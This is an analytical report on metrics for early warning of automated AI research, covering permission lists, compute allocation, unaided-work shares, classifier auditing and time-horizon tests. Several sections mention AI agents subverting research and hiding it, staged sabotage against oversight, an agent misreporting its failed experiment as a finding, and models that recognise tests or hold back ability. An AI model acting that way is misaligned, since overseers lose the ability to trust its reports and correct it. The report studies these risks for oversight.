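The three operational metrics follow research as it happens. The first uses software to record how researchers spend their time. A shift from writing code to directing and checking agents is strong evidence of automation, although a change in company priorities could look similar. The other two are the share of AI-produced work with defects and the number of real attempts by AI systems to subvert research. Both are expensive to track and arrive late. Some defects take months to surface, so the latest months will always look better than they were. The count of subversion attempts includes only those that someone caught, so it could rise because the company has improved its monitoring,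 or stay low because the agents have become better at hiding.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests another operational measure, the number and length of the experiments that agents run.

 

This 2026 review of forecasting methods argues that the leading companies are best placed to collect such early signs. OpenAI already publishes a related figure, the number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August 2026. But its computing power had also grown, which allows more experiments whoever runs them.

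The four organisational metrics are the number of researchers and how their performance varies, the division of computing power, the capital share of research spending, and the list of actions that AI systems have permission to take. Companies already hold most of this information, so these metrics are fairly easy to collect. But headcount is a poor early indicator. As Chan and colleagues note, people may become more valuable until automation is nearly complete, because they do the remaining work that limits overall progress. A company might keep hiring until shortly before it needed far fewer researchers.

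### Permission lists

An AI permission list sets out which actions AI systems may take and how much human review each needs. These actions might include changing production code, starting a training run, deploying a model or opening sensitive data. For each action, the company records the normal rule, such as "no review required", and any notable exceptions.

The list of agents' permissions can give early warning because permission normally comes before use. For example, agents cannot routinely launch large training runs on their own until someone lets them. The list also has no sampling error, and the company knows the exact day it changed. Keeping it takes moderate effort, since a company that uses agents has to decide on permissions anyway and only needs to collect those decisions in one place.

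Suppose a company lists 20 important actions, and agents may take three of them without review in January and nine in June (invented figures). The rise is informative, but the count gives editing a test script the same weight as starting a month-long training run. It is better to choose the few actions that matter most in advance and raise an alert when the permission for any of them changes. The company can gain more time by raising the alert when a team requests the wider permission, before it is granted.

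The main weakness is that practice can drift from the rules. Managers may grant exceptions freely, or reviewers may approve everything they see. If reviewers approve 99.8% of requests within a few seconds (again, an invented figure), the agents effectively have the permission already. A company can check its approval logs for this. A harder problem is that the same permission can come to cover more work. Permission to edit research code might mean fixing typos this year and redesigning the training method next year, so a more capable model could take over much more of the work without any change to the list.

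### Where the computing power goes

Agents need computing power, so a company that hands them more research should see more of its computing go to internal inference, which is running models for its own staff. Chan and colleagues propose breaking down a company's computing use by activity, such as training, experiments, internal inference and serving customers. They suggest comparing internal inference with customer use to distinguish automation from ordinary growth.

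For example, a company might use 10 units of computing for internal inference and 100 for customers. If both figures double, the company has grown, but the ratio of internal to customer use is still 0.10. If internal use triples while customer use doubles, the ratio rises to 0.15, which suggests that agents are doing more work.

This indicator lags behind the decision to use agents, but it should change before their work produces better models. It can also move quickly. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's use of AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 a day in June, staying near that level into July, and then climbing to roughly $600 by late August. Willison's best guess was that the later climb happened because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's November study put the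 figure at $2,400 a day at list prices, though it may not have used the same method. A company that checked this indicator once a quarter could have seen most of the summer's rise only after it was over.

The ratio can mislead in both directions. A more efficient model does the same work with less computing, so internal use could fall while automation increases. A drop in customer demand would raise the ratio without any change in research. The ratio would also rise if companies kept their best models in-house, which half of the 20 researchers who addressed the question in interviews with Field and colleagues expected. That rise would at least draw attention to something important, since outsiders would know less about those models.

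Outsiders can only roughly estimate how AI companies divide their computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with roughly 10% going to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other work, but these categories do not show how much computing agents used. Companies regard the detailed split as highly sensitive because it would help competitors. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect it in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals.

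### The capital share of research spending

The capital share is the part of a company's research budget that goes on computing:

capital share = computing costs for research / total research spending × 100.

If AI takes over work that people used to do, computing's share of total spending, which also includes pay and other costs, should rise. Companies can easily calculate this share from accounts they already keep, and disclosing it is less sensitive than disclosing a full breakdown of their computing use.

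However, the capital share responds to much more than automation. A company that spends $60 million on computing and $40 million on everything else has a capital share of 60% (all the amounts in this example are invented). If it spends another $15 million on agents, the share rises to 65%. If it instead triples its computing budget to train larger models, the share rises to 82%, even though people do the same work as before. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports an increase of about this size at OpenAI, which committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. That total includes more than research, but growth on this scale could easily hide the effect of automation.

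The capital share also becomes less sensitive as it nears 100%. If computing takes 90% of the budget and pay takes 10%, cutting the payroll in half raises the share only to about 95%. A company could get a clearer signal by comparing its spending on agents with its spending on researchers, leaving out training runs. Spending $600 a day on agents for each researcher comes to about $150,000 over 250 working days, and spending $2,400 a day comes to $600,000.

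Public accounts are too broad and published too late to replace internal figures. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure covers the whole company and became public in late October, nearly four months after the period ended.

### Which metrics give early warning

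One objection to the catalogue is that most of its metrics are lagging proxies. Chan and colleagues concede that many are, and that there may be much less room to act by the time the readings look worrying.

Seven of the 14 indicators lag: computing efficiency, staff views, researchers' time, defects, subversion incidents, headcount and the capital share. Staff views are a partial exception if the survey asks about the next six months. Five can move before agents take over the work in question: scores on research tasks, comparisons between people and AI, tests of oversight, tests for misalignment and the permission list. The division of computing power and AI's role in major decisions fall in between. They show that a change has begun, but possibly before it affects the pace of research.

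Andrew Hopkins, a safety researcher whom API quoted approvingly, argued that an indicator should measure how well the controls work, and that it is "ultimately of little consequence" whether people call it leading or lagging. This is persuasive for safeguards, which a company can repair at any time. It is less persuasive for thresholds, because if a reading arrives after the crossing, the company has already lost the months it needed to prepare. Lagging indicators are still useful for checking whether the leading ones are reliable.

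A more serious difficulty follows from Amdahl's law. Chan and colleagues point out that automating the last human activity that limits the pace of research, such as setting the overall direction, might barely change the metrics. An average will always be a weak indicator of this kind of change. It is better to name the activities that still depend on people and watch each one separately, using its entry on the permission list and the questions managers answer when they approve a major decision.

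The table applies HSE's pairing to six of these indicators. It leaves out the capital share because larger training runs can obscure its signal. The reading intervals are suggestions, based on how quickly each indicator can change. As in a refinery, a mismatch within a pair is a reason to investigate. For instance, if the permission list hasn't changed but AI plays a growing part in major decisions, human approval may have become a formality.

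| Pair | Indicator | Event it anticipates | How often to read it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent of automation | Leading: scores on research tasks | Researchers hand that kind of work to agents | With every new model, before staff use it widely | Tests are simpler than real research |
| Extent of automation | Lagging: internal inference relative to customer use | Research speeds up | Weekly | Efficiency and customer demand also change it |
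| Control of decisions | Leading: AI permission list | Agents take major actions without review | At every request for a wider permission | Practice can differ from the rules |
| Control of decisions | Lagging: AI's part in high-stakes decisions | People stop making the important choices themselves | At every major decision, with a monthly summary | Staff may understate AI's part |
| Quality of oversight | Leading: share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Real sabotage gets past the company's checks | With every new model and every change to monitoring | Staged attempts may differ from real ones |
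| Quality of oversight | Lagging: defects in AI-produced work that reviewers missed | Errors build up in later models | Monthly | Recent defects may not have surfaced yet |

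## Measuring the share of research done without humans

The unaided share seems to be the most direct indicator of automation that a company could have. The published figures that seem to measure it differ widely. Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. OpenAI put its October figure at 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and a count of lines of code at Anthropic gives more than 80%. These figures can all be true because each is a share of something different, so a company has to choose the unit of work before it can set an alert level.

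### One month of work in two units

In a hypothetical example, a company's researchers have 1,000 tasks in a month. Most, such as plotting a result, would take a skilled person half an hour. Others would take four hours, and 50 would take 40 hours. The researchers give every task to an agent first and step in when it gets stuck.

| Length of task | Tasks | Human-hours | Unaided success | Tasks done unaided | Human-hours done unaided |
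|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 800 | 400 | 90% | 720 | 360 |
| Four hours | 150 | 600 | 40% | 60 | 240 |
| Forty hours | 50 | 2,000 | 2% | 1 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 3,000 | | 781 | 640 |

Agents finish 781 of the 1,000 tasks alone, so the unaided share is 78% by count. People would have needed 3,000 hours to do all the tasks but only 640 hours to do those 781, so the share is 21% by human-hours.

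The two figures also respond to different kinds of progress. If agents became perfect at half-hour tasks, the share by count would rise from 78% to 86%, but the share by hours would only rise from 21% to 23%. If they instead began to finish 20% of the forty-hour projects, the share by count would only rise from 78% to 79%, but the share by hours would rise from 21% to 33%. The second change matters far more to a company worried about AI taking over whole research projects, and an alert based on the count would miss it.

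Measuring the share in human-hours requires someone to estimate how long a person would have taken, and the long tasks dominate the result. If the fifty projects would take twenty hours each, the share is 31% rather than 21%. There are also few long tasks, so their success rate is uncertain. One success in fifty is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from almost zero to about 11% (a 95% interval), which puts the share between 20% and 27%.

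In either unit, the unaided share excludes work that agents do on tasks where a human helps. An agent might do 38 hours of a 40-hour project before a researcher corrects one mistake, and the project would count as zero. The share could therefore stay low while agents did most of the work, then rise quickly once the last corrections became unnecessary. A company can anticipate this rise if it also records how much human time each aided task needed.

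### Lines of code, tokens, runtime and decisions

Lines of code probably get so much attention because they are easy to count. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its production codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. But when Anthropic polled 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that their output had risen only about fourfold.

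That estimate is a guess, though it is reasonable to expect that eight times the code has less than eight times the value. In a July note on this growth, METR (2026) pointed out that the value of the extra code depends on how important code is compared with researchers' other work. METR also noted that some of the extra code may add nothing to research, for instance if people produce it because they enjoy having AI write it.

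The figure is also easy to misquote. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) describes a widely shared post that misreported 80% of the code as 80% of the engineers.

Counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, captures more than coding work. OpenAI adds up the tokens its researchers' agents use and values them at list prices. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's agents used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September, while the figure at the 90th percentile more than doubled in a month, to $23,000. OpenAI warned that such increases can reflect a switch to more expensive models, or changes in how the models and the software around them behave, as well as more activity. Likewise, a company could halve its figure by moving to a cheaper model, without people taking back any work.

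Measuring agent runtime avoids the problem of prices. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total was lower than the humans'. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* puts this at 24.8 hours of agent runtime for every eight-hour human day, including agents that run in parallel and subagents that other agents start. Agents therefore account for 76% of the combined workdays (3.1 of 4.1), but this doesn't show how much of the research they do. An agent may finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or spend all night on an approach that fails. The failed attempt adds more to the runtime total, and the total falls when a company's models get faster.

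Decisions count for very little in any of these units. A research director might spend an hour choosing which of five projects gets most of the computing power, and then write one paragraph about it. That hour is a tiny part of the month's work, but it determines what hundreds of agents do next. Suppose managers made all 20 decisions of this kind in the invented month. AI's share of those decisions would be zero, even though agents did 78% of the tasks. Human-hours are the best single unit for research work, but a company should count its major decisions separately.

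### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

A company needs a list of the work it is measuring, whatever unit it uses. Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that breaks about 1,000 American jobs into tasks, but its descriptions are too broad for this purpose. For example, the job closest to AI researcher includes the task "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

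Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a more detailed list of over sixty tasks. Epoch AI grouped them into the six phases that OpenAI later borrowed:

- Decide: what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build: code and datasets.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and serving models to users.
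- Analyse: experiments, models, deployments and other people's work.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each phase has subcategories. "Run", for example, covers monitoring runs, maintaining the hardware, and keeping models available to users. When Epoch AI was unsure whether to split a task, it asked whether AI would plausibly automate the parts at very different times. This rule is useful for early warning because a broad category can hide that agents have taken over half of it.

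Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming or polishing of text | The work, much as before |
| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drive the work and review all of it |
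| 3 | Collaborates | Large pieces, under close direction | Make the choices and join the pieces together |
| 4 | Leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct and approve |
| 5 | Autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

The levels are in order, but the gaps between them are not equal, so averaging them makes little sense. A company with every task at level 3 has the same average as one with half its tasks at level 1 and half at level 5, but the second company has handed half its research over to machines. It is better to report how much work is at each level.

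Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It also notes that future AI might improve AI by routes that look nothing like human research, and a list based on human work would then miss what matters. On a smaller scale, agents may never need to write a memo of key findings if they can pass on the information in some other way, so "write a memo" could stay at a low level forever without slowing research.

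### Claude's 26%

Anthropic used this scale to rate its own work. Bodkin and colleagues report that, as of August 2026, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, and that more than 90% was at "collaborates" or above. The company plans to publish the measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

The two figures describe the same work, so Anthropic's research looks one-quarter or nine-tenths automated depending on which level counts as "automated". Neither figure measures the share of work done without human help. At level 4 a person still supervises and corrects the work, so only level 5 comes close to unaided work. Anthropic's 26% and OpenAI's 46% therefore don't show that OpenAI is further ahead.

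The boundary between levels 3 and 4 is also a matter of judgment. At least 64% of the work appears to have been at "collaborates", if the 26% includes anything more autonomous. If raters became slightly more generous and moved a tenth of that work up a level, the headline figure would rise from 26% to about 32% without any change in how people worked. Applying the same standard each time matters a great deal because the public is supposed to follow the series over time. Anthropic said in September that it planned to give outside evaluators access to its systems and data to monitor these measures. Evaluators could test consistency by independently rating a sample of the same work.

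### OpenAI's success rates

OpenAI has come closer to measuring the unaided share directly. Between March and October, its measure rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. By October, agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March.

Neither band covers tasks longer than eight hours, which accounted for two-thirds of the human-hours in the invented month above. Success rates on tasks of four to eight hours are weak evidence of how agents would do on a project that takes weeks. In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system able to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with a 35% success rate on much shorter tasks, because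 the definition requires only that the system can do such work with direction, while the 35% is how often agents managed ordinary requests without any help.

The unaided rate varies more with the type of work than with its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code. Monitoring belongs to Epoch AI's "run" phase and writing code belongs to its "build" phase, so agents may be nearly ready to take over one phase while still needing constant help in another.

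OpenAI measured agents' output in tokens and found that high-level planning was a minimal part of it. This is weak evidence about who makes the plans. A plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, so planning would be a small share of tokens even if agents did all of it.

### How a classifier judges success

Agents at a large company run too many sessions for people to review each one. OpenAI therefore used what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts other agents' work into categories. Anthropic uses a similar method on its customers' conversations. For its January report on economic uses of Claude, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude a fixed set of questions about anonymised transcripts, including how much autonomy the user had given Claude and whether Claude had succeeded.

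To calculate an unaided share by task length, a company needs to judge how long a person would have taken on each session's task, whether the task succeeded, and whether anyone had to intervene. The human time is always an estimate, since nobody did the task by hand.

Success is harder to judge, because an agent's statement that it has finished is weak evidence. The classifier needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as whether the code ran or whether a later experiment confirmed the result. For its September charts, OpenAI used only tasks whose true outcome it could find, and dropped data points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

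These exclusions can change the result a lot. Suppose, using numbers invented to match OpenAI's result, that a classifier reviews 1,000 tasks and cannot determine the outcome of 300. Of the other 700, agents completed 322 unaided, which gives 46%. The true figure is 32% if all the uncertain tasks were failures, and 62% if all were unaided successes. The uncertain tasks are also unlikely to be a random selection. It is much easier to tell whether an agent fixed a crashed run than whether it had a good research idea, so the measure over-represents work that is easy to check.

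The third judgment separates success from unaided success:

unaided success rate = success rate × share of successes without intervention.

In the six months before its September report, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. If agents succeed at 60% of tasks and people intervene in 55% of those successes (these figures are also invented), the unaided success rate is 27%. Two companies with equally capable agents could therefore report 60% and 27%, depending on whether they count successes that involved human intervention.

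Session records miss some human interventions. If a researcher copies an agent's code into another window and repairs it there, the record wrongly shows an unaided success. A researcher may also give up on a failed attempt and write a clearer request in a new session. The record may then show a failure and an unaided success, although the new instructions made the difference. OpenAI also notes that its figures on agent use cover most but not all of that use, because researchers' tools change so quickly.

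Even a fairly accurate classifier distorts the extremes. Suppose it is right about 90% of successes and 90% of failures. For the forty-hour projects in the invented month, where agents truly succeed 2% of the time, the classifier would report

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6%.

Nearly all of those reported successes are mistakes. For half-hour tasks, the same classifier would report 82% instead of 90%. Overall, the measured unaided share would fall from 78% to 72% by count and rise from 21% to 27% by human-hours. A company most needs an accurate reading on long tasks, but as long as success on them is rare, the classifier's errors will far outnumber the real successes.

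### When the work changes along with the agents

Even with a perfect classifier, the overall success rate can rise simply because researchers change what they delegate. Suppose that in both March and October, agents complete 70% of the easier two-to-four-hour tasks and 10% of the harder ones. If the easier tasks grow from 22% to 60% of what researchers delegate, the overall success rate rises from 23% to 46%, which reproduces OpenAI's entire increase without any improvement in the agents.

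This probably isn't what happened. OpenAI found that researchers delegated longer and more high-level tasks over the year, which would tend to lower the success rate and hide some of the agents' improvement. But the success rate alone can't show how much agents have improved, because it also depends on the mix of tasks. Outside events can change that mix too, as when a company pauses training and its researchers have fewer runs to monitor.

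The share of research done without humans also depends on how much researchers delegate. If they hand over half of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents complete 46% of those, agents are doing 23% of all such tasks. That share could rise quickly if researchers became more willing to delegate, even if agents' completion rate stayed the same.

Successful automation can also lower the measured share, because people may stop recording tasks that agents have taken over. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers troubleshoot experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. A list of what people at OpenAI do all day would no longer include that team's sessions. The half-hour tasks in the invented month could disappear from the records in the same way, since people may stop thinking of them as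 tasks once agents do them routinely. Without those 800 tasks, the unaided share falls from 78% to about 30% by count, and from 21% to 11% by hours.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort. A survey that asks researchers what fraction of their current work AI does could therefore produce the same result every year even as AI automates more tasks, because researchers move on to the work AI cannot yet do.

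New work, by contrast, raises the measured share. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and Aigazine reports that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without AI. Some of it may have been valuable, but it did not replace anything people had been doing. If agents in the invented month did another 1,000 human-hours of optional charts and experiments, the unaided share by hours would rise from 21% to 41%, although people would still be doing everything they did before.

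A participant in a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, called the fraction of work done by AI a "relatively useless" measure because having AI changes what work a company does. This criticism is fair if the denominator is whatever work the company did that month, but it goes too far if the company fixes the list of work in advance.

The last problem is what counts as human involvement. On Epoch AI's scale, the main difference between "leads" and "autonomous" is that at "leads" a person supervises and approves the work. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this person isn't required to understand any of the work, and argue that approval without understanding is meaningless. They quote an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who says that people have little choice but to have one copy of Astra read another's output, although they were still reading the code a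 generation or so earlier.

Approving work without reading it affects the two companies' measures in opposite ways. On Anthropic's scale, the work may stay at level 4 when it belongs at level 5, which understates automation. In OpenAI's measure, a researcher who doesn't read the output has no reason to intervene, so an agent's work may count as an unaided success even if it contains a mistake. The unaided share can therefore rise because agents have improved or because people have stopped checking, and the second is much more worrying. Bodkin and colleagues note that intervention rates can't be used to distinguish these causes, because a person can send work back after seeing a bad result without understanding the code.

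### A procedure for measuring the share

A company can deal with most of these problems by measuring a fixed list of tasks. It could start from Epoch AI's sixty or so, add whatever is specific to its own research, and keep the list unchanged for a year. Each task gets a weight, the number of human-hours that the company spent on it in a base period, ideally before agents did much of it. The unaided share is then

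sum of (base hours × current unaided rate) / sum of base hours.

Statisticians often measure inflation similarly, by pricing the same basket of goods every month. The fixed weights keep a task on the list after people have stopped doing it, and keep new work from adding to the total. The company should record new work on a separate list. After a year it can draw up a new list with new weights, and calculate the share with both lists for a few months so that the change of list isn't mistaken for a change in automation. When it revises its classifier, it should likewise calculate the share with both the old and new versions for a few months.

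The current rates have to cover all instances of a task, including those that researchers kept for themselves, or the share will depend on what they delegate. A classifier can provide a first estimate, and people should then audit a sample. Drawing tasks at random would waste most of the effort, because most tasks are short and contribute few hours. A standard rule in survey sampling makes the number of audits in each group proportional to

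share of human-hours × √(p × (1 − p)),

where p is the expected unaided rate. The rule gives more audits to groups that carry a lot of weight or whose outcomes are hard to predict. For 100 audits of the invented month, it gives the following result:

| Length of task | Share of human-hours | Audits if drawn at random | Audits under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 13% | 80 | 17 |
| Four hours | 20% | 15 | 43 |
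| Forty hours | 67% | 5 | 40 |

The standard error, the typical size of the error due to sampling, falls from about 4.9 percentage points to 2.3. The company won't know p beforehand, but last month's figure is good enough to decide how many audits to do.

For each sampled task, the auditor should check whether the result was sound and ask the researcher whether anyone had repaired it outside the session. The audits also show how often the classifier is wrong, which allows the company to correct its other results. If the classifier makes errors at the same rate e on successes and failures, then

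true rate = (reported rate − e) / (1 − 2e).

With e at 10%, the correction brings the misleading 11.6% for forty-hour projects back to 2%. This depends on an accurate estimate of e. If e is really 8%, the true rate is 4.3%, so for long tasks it is safer to rely on the audits.

An auditor should also find out whether the person who approved the work understood it. The comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose would test this in a meeting, without help from AI. By their calculation, 22 such audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if people don't adequately understand a tenth of the work. They estimate that a pilot of this size would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time over three months, or roughly 45 hours per audit. That is too much time to audit 100 tasks a month this way, but a company could check outcomes for all 100 and hold full comprehension audits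 for a handful. It could also report work that people approved without understanding as a separate category, rather than counting it as supervised.

Finally, the company should report the results separately for each activity, and the share of tasks whose outcome it couldn't determine. OpenAI's 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code would average 52% if the two had equal weight. If the company then did twice as much monitoring, the average would rise to 61%, even though the agents hadn't improved at either activity.

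An average would also hide changes in the last activities that humans still do, which matter most under Amdahl's law. Suppose deciding what to work on takes 5% of a company's human-hours, and the unaided rate for those decisions rises from zero to 60% in one quarter. The overall share would rise by only three percentage points.

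## Using capability tests as the earliest signal

The unaided share starts to rise only once researchers have handed work to agents. A capability test can give an earlier signal, because a company can run it on a model that nobody has used yet. Even when a model can do a task, researchers still have to learn to trust it, someone has to connect it to the company's code and data, and teams have to change how they work.

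Epoch AI tested models on work that its staff do regularly and found that Claude Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt. Epoch dropped the task from its test and now partly automates it in daily work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

Models used to gain abilities long before those abilities became useful. In early 2025 the best models could do about half of the software tasks that take people an hour, yet they slowed experienced open-source developers down. More recent models speed developers up, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The delay is probably shorter now because AI companies have the tools and habits for using new models. For example, the jump in agent use at OpenAI last August probably came from access to a new model. A company that tests a model only after giving it to staff may therefore get no lead time.

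### How METR estimates a time horizon

The best-known test of this kind measures an AI system's time horizon. This is the length of task the system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a person. METR introduced the method in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which began with 170 tasks, mostly in software. The shortest, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, took people a few seconds. Converting data from one format to another took about an hour, and making a financial program run 30 times faster took eight hours.

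METR then paid skilled people to do most of the tasks, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one slow person doesn't dominate the result. (Times of one hour and four hours give two hours, rather than two and a half.) Agents attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve to their results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

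Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is 50%, whatever the value of β. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success but only 15 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a β of about 1, which means that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The curve predicts a success rate of about 20% on four-hour tasks.

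A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it is not 50% on every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can therefore be ready to take over some kinds of work well before its horizon reaches the length of the tasks involved.

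The people METR timed were also new to the code they worked on. When Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the regular maintainers of some of METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 40 hours would take a maintainer about two to eight. The comparison covered only a small set of tasks, but it suggests a company should be careful about reading a horizon as hours of its own researchers' time.

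The trend in AI time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The trend also isn't perfectly even. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

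### Results from November 2026

Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. They now double roughly every 3.6 months, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). These results come from METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers publicly available models. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones to its collection.

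The shorter doubling time has a large effect on where a company should set its alert. If horizons grow at a steady rate,

alert level = threshold / 2^(lead time / doubling time).

Suppose a company sets its threshold at a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and needs six months to respond (both figures are invented). If the horizon doubles every seven months, the alert level is 92 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the alert level is 53 hours, not far above the working week that models have already reached. If the horizon estimate were off by a factor of 2.3, the expected crossing would move by more than four months in either direction, which could use up most of the six-month lead time.

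Models did much worse on METR's tests of tasks that require judgement. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also reports, though, that newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

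Part of the explanation is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning works best when software can check an answer immediately, as it can in much of mathematics and coding. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

Epoch AI found similar results when it tested models on its own work. Its staff graded them on tasks such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics, using the standards they apply to each other. In October the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count this as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of that work if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it gave the models it was testing too few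 tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard, including the two at the top of Epoch's capability index. That index combines many benchmarks into a single scale (Epoch AI, *Epoch Capabilities Index*), so a model can lead on benchmarks in general and still not do a research group's work to the standard its staff expect.

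Epoch is a small research group rather than an AI company, and its staff were grading work that might replace their own. But its test covers the kind of mistake that matters in AI research. An agent that misreads its own broken experiment can send a whole project in the wrong direction, yet it would get full marks on a test that only checks whether the code ran.

### Running out of hard tasks

A test becomes saturated when models can do nearly everything in it. Understanding AI, a newsletter, describes how this happened to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that was once a standard benchmark. The best model scored 43.9% in 2020, 86.4% in 2023 and 90.2% in 2025. Scores could not rise much further, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The exam could no longer measure AI progress, so someone who saw only the last few scores might mistakenly think that progress had slowed.

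The first sign that a time-horizon test is saturating is growing uncertainty in its estimates. METR needs tasks that a model fails to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. When there are few failures, the horizon could be almost any length above a certain minimum. In January 2026, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude Opus 4.6 came out soon afterwards, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the model could solve 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

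Longer tasks take more work to add because someone has to time people doing them. Suppose a company wants 30 new tasks that each take a month, or 160 hours, and has three people attempt each one (again, these figures are invented). That comes to 14,400 hours, over seven years of full-time work for one person, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts in the original study. Some attempts will also fail. In the study's largest set of tasks, about 460 attempts produced only 286 usable times. Timing a month-long task takes at least a month, however many people the company hires, and at the current pace AI time horizons grow by about a fifth in that time.

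Cotra also doubts that horizons mean much beyond a few weeks. People usually divide a year-long software project into smaller pieces, and a group of agents might do the same. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage the project while others did the pieces, and they might make progress on projects of any size. Cotra doesn't expect this to work fully, because it helps when everyone understands the larger project. But a company should not assume that it is safe just because no single agent can do a year's work.

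### Models that recognise a test

METR's *Progress Report* states that AI systems typically know when someone is testing them and behave better as a result. It adds that capable models may also hold back on other evaluations. The evidence that models behave better under testing is stronger than the evidence that they hide ability. But hidden ability would be the more serious problem for an early warning system, because a model's score would stay below the alert level after its real ability had passed it.

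One sign is that a model does better in ordinary use than its test scores predict. A company can test for this by preparing two versions of the same tasks, one that looks like a benchmark and one that looks like a normal request from a researcher. If a model succeeds in 80 of 200 attempts at the first version and 110 of 200 at the second (invented figures), the difference of 15 percentage points is about three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The company should then use the higher figure. A small difference is less informative, since the model may have recognised both versions as tests.

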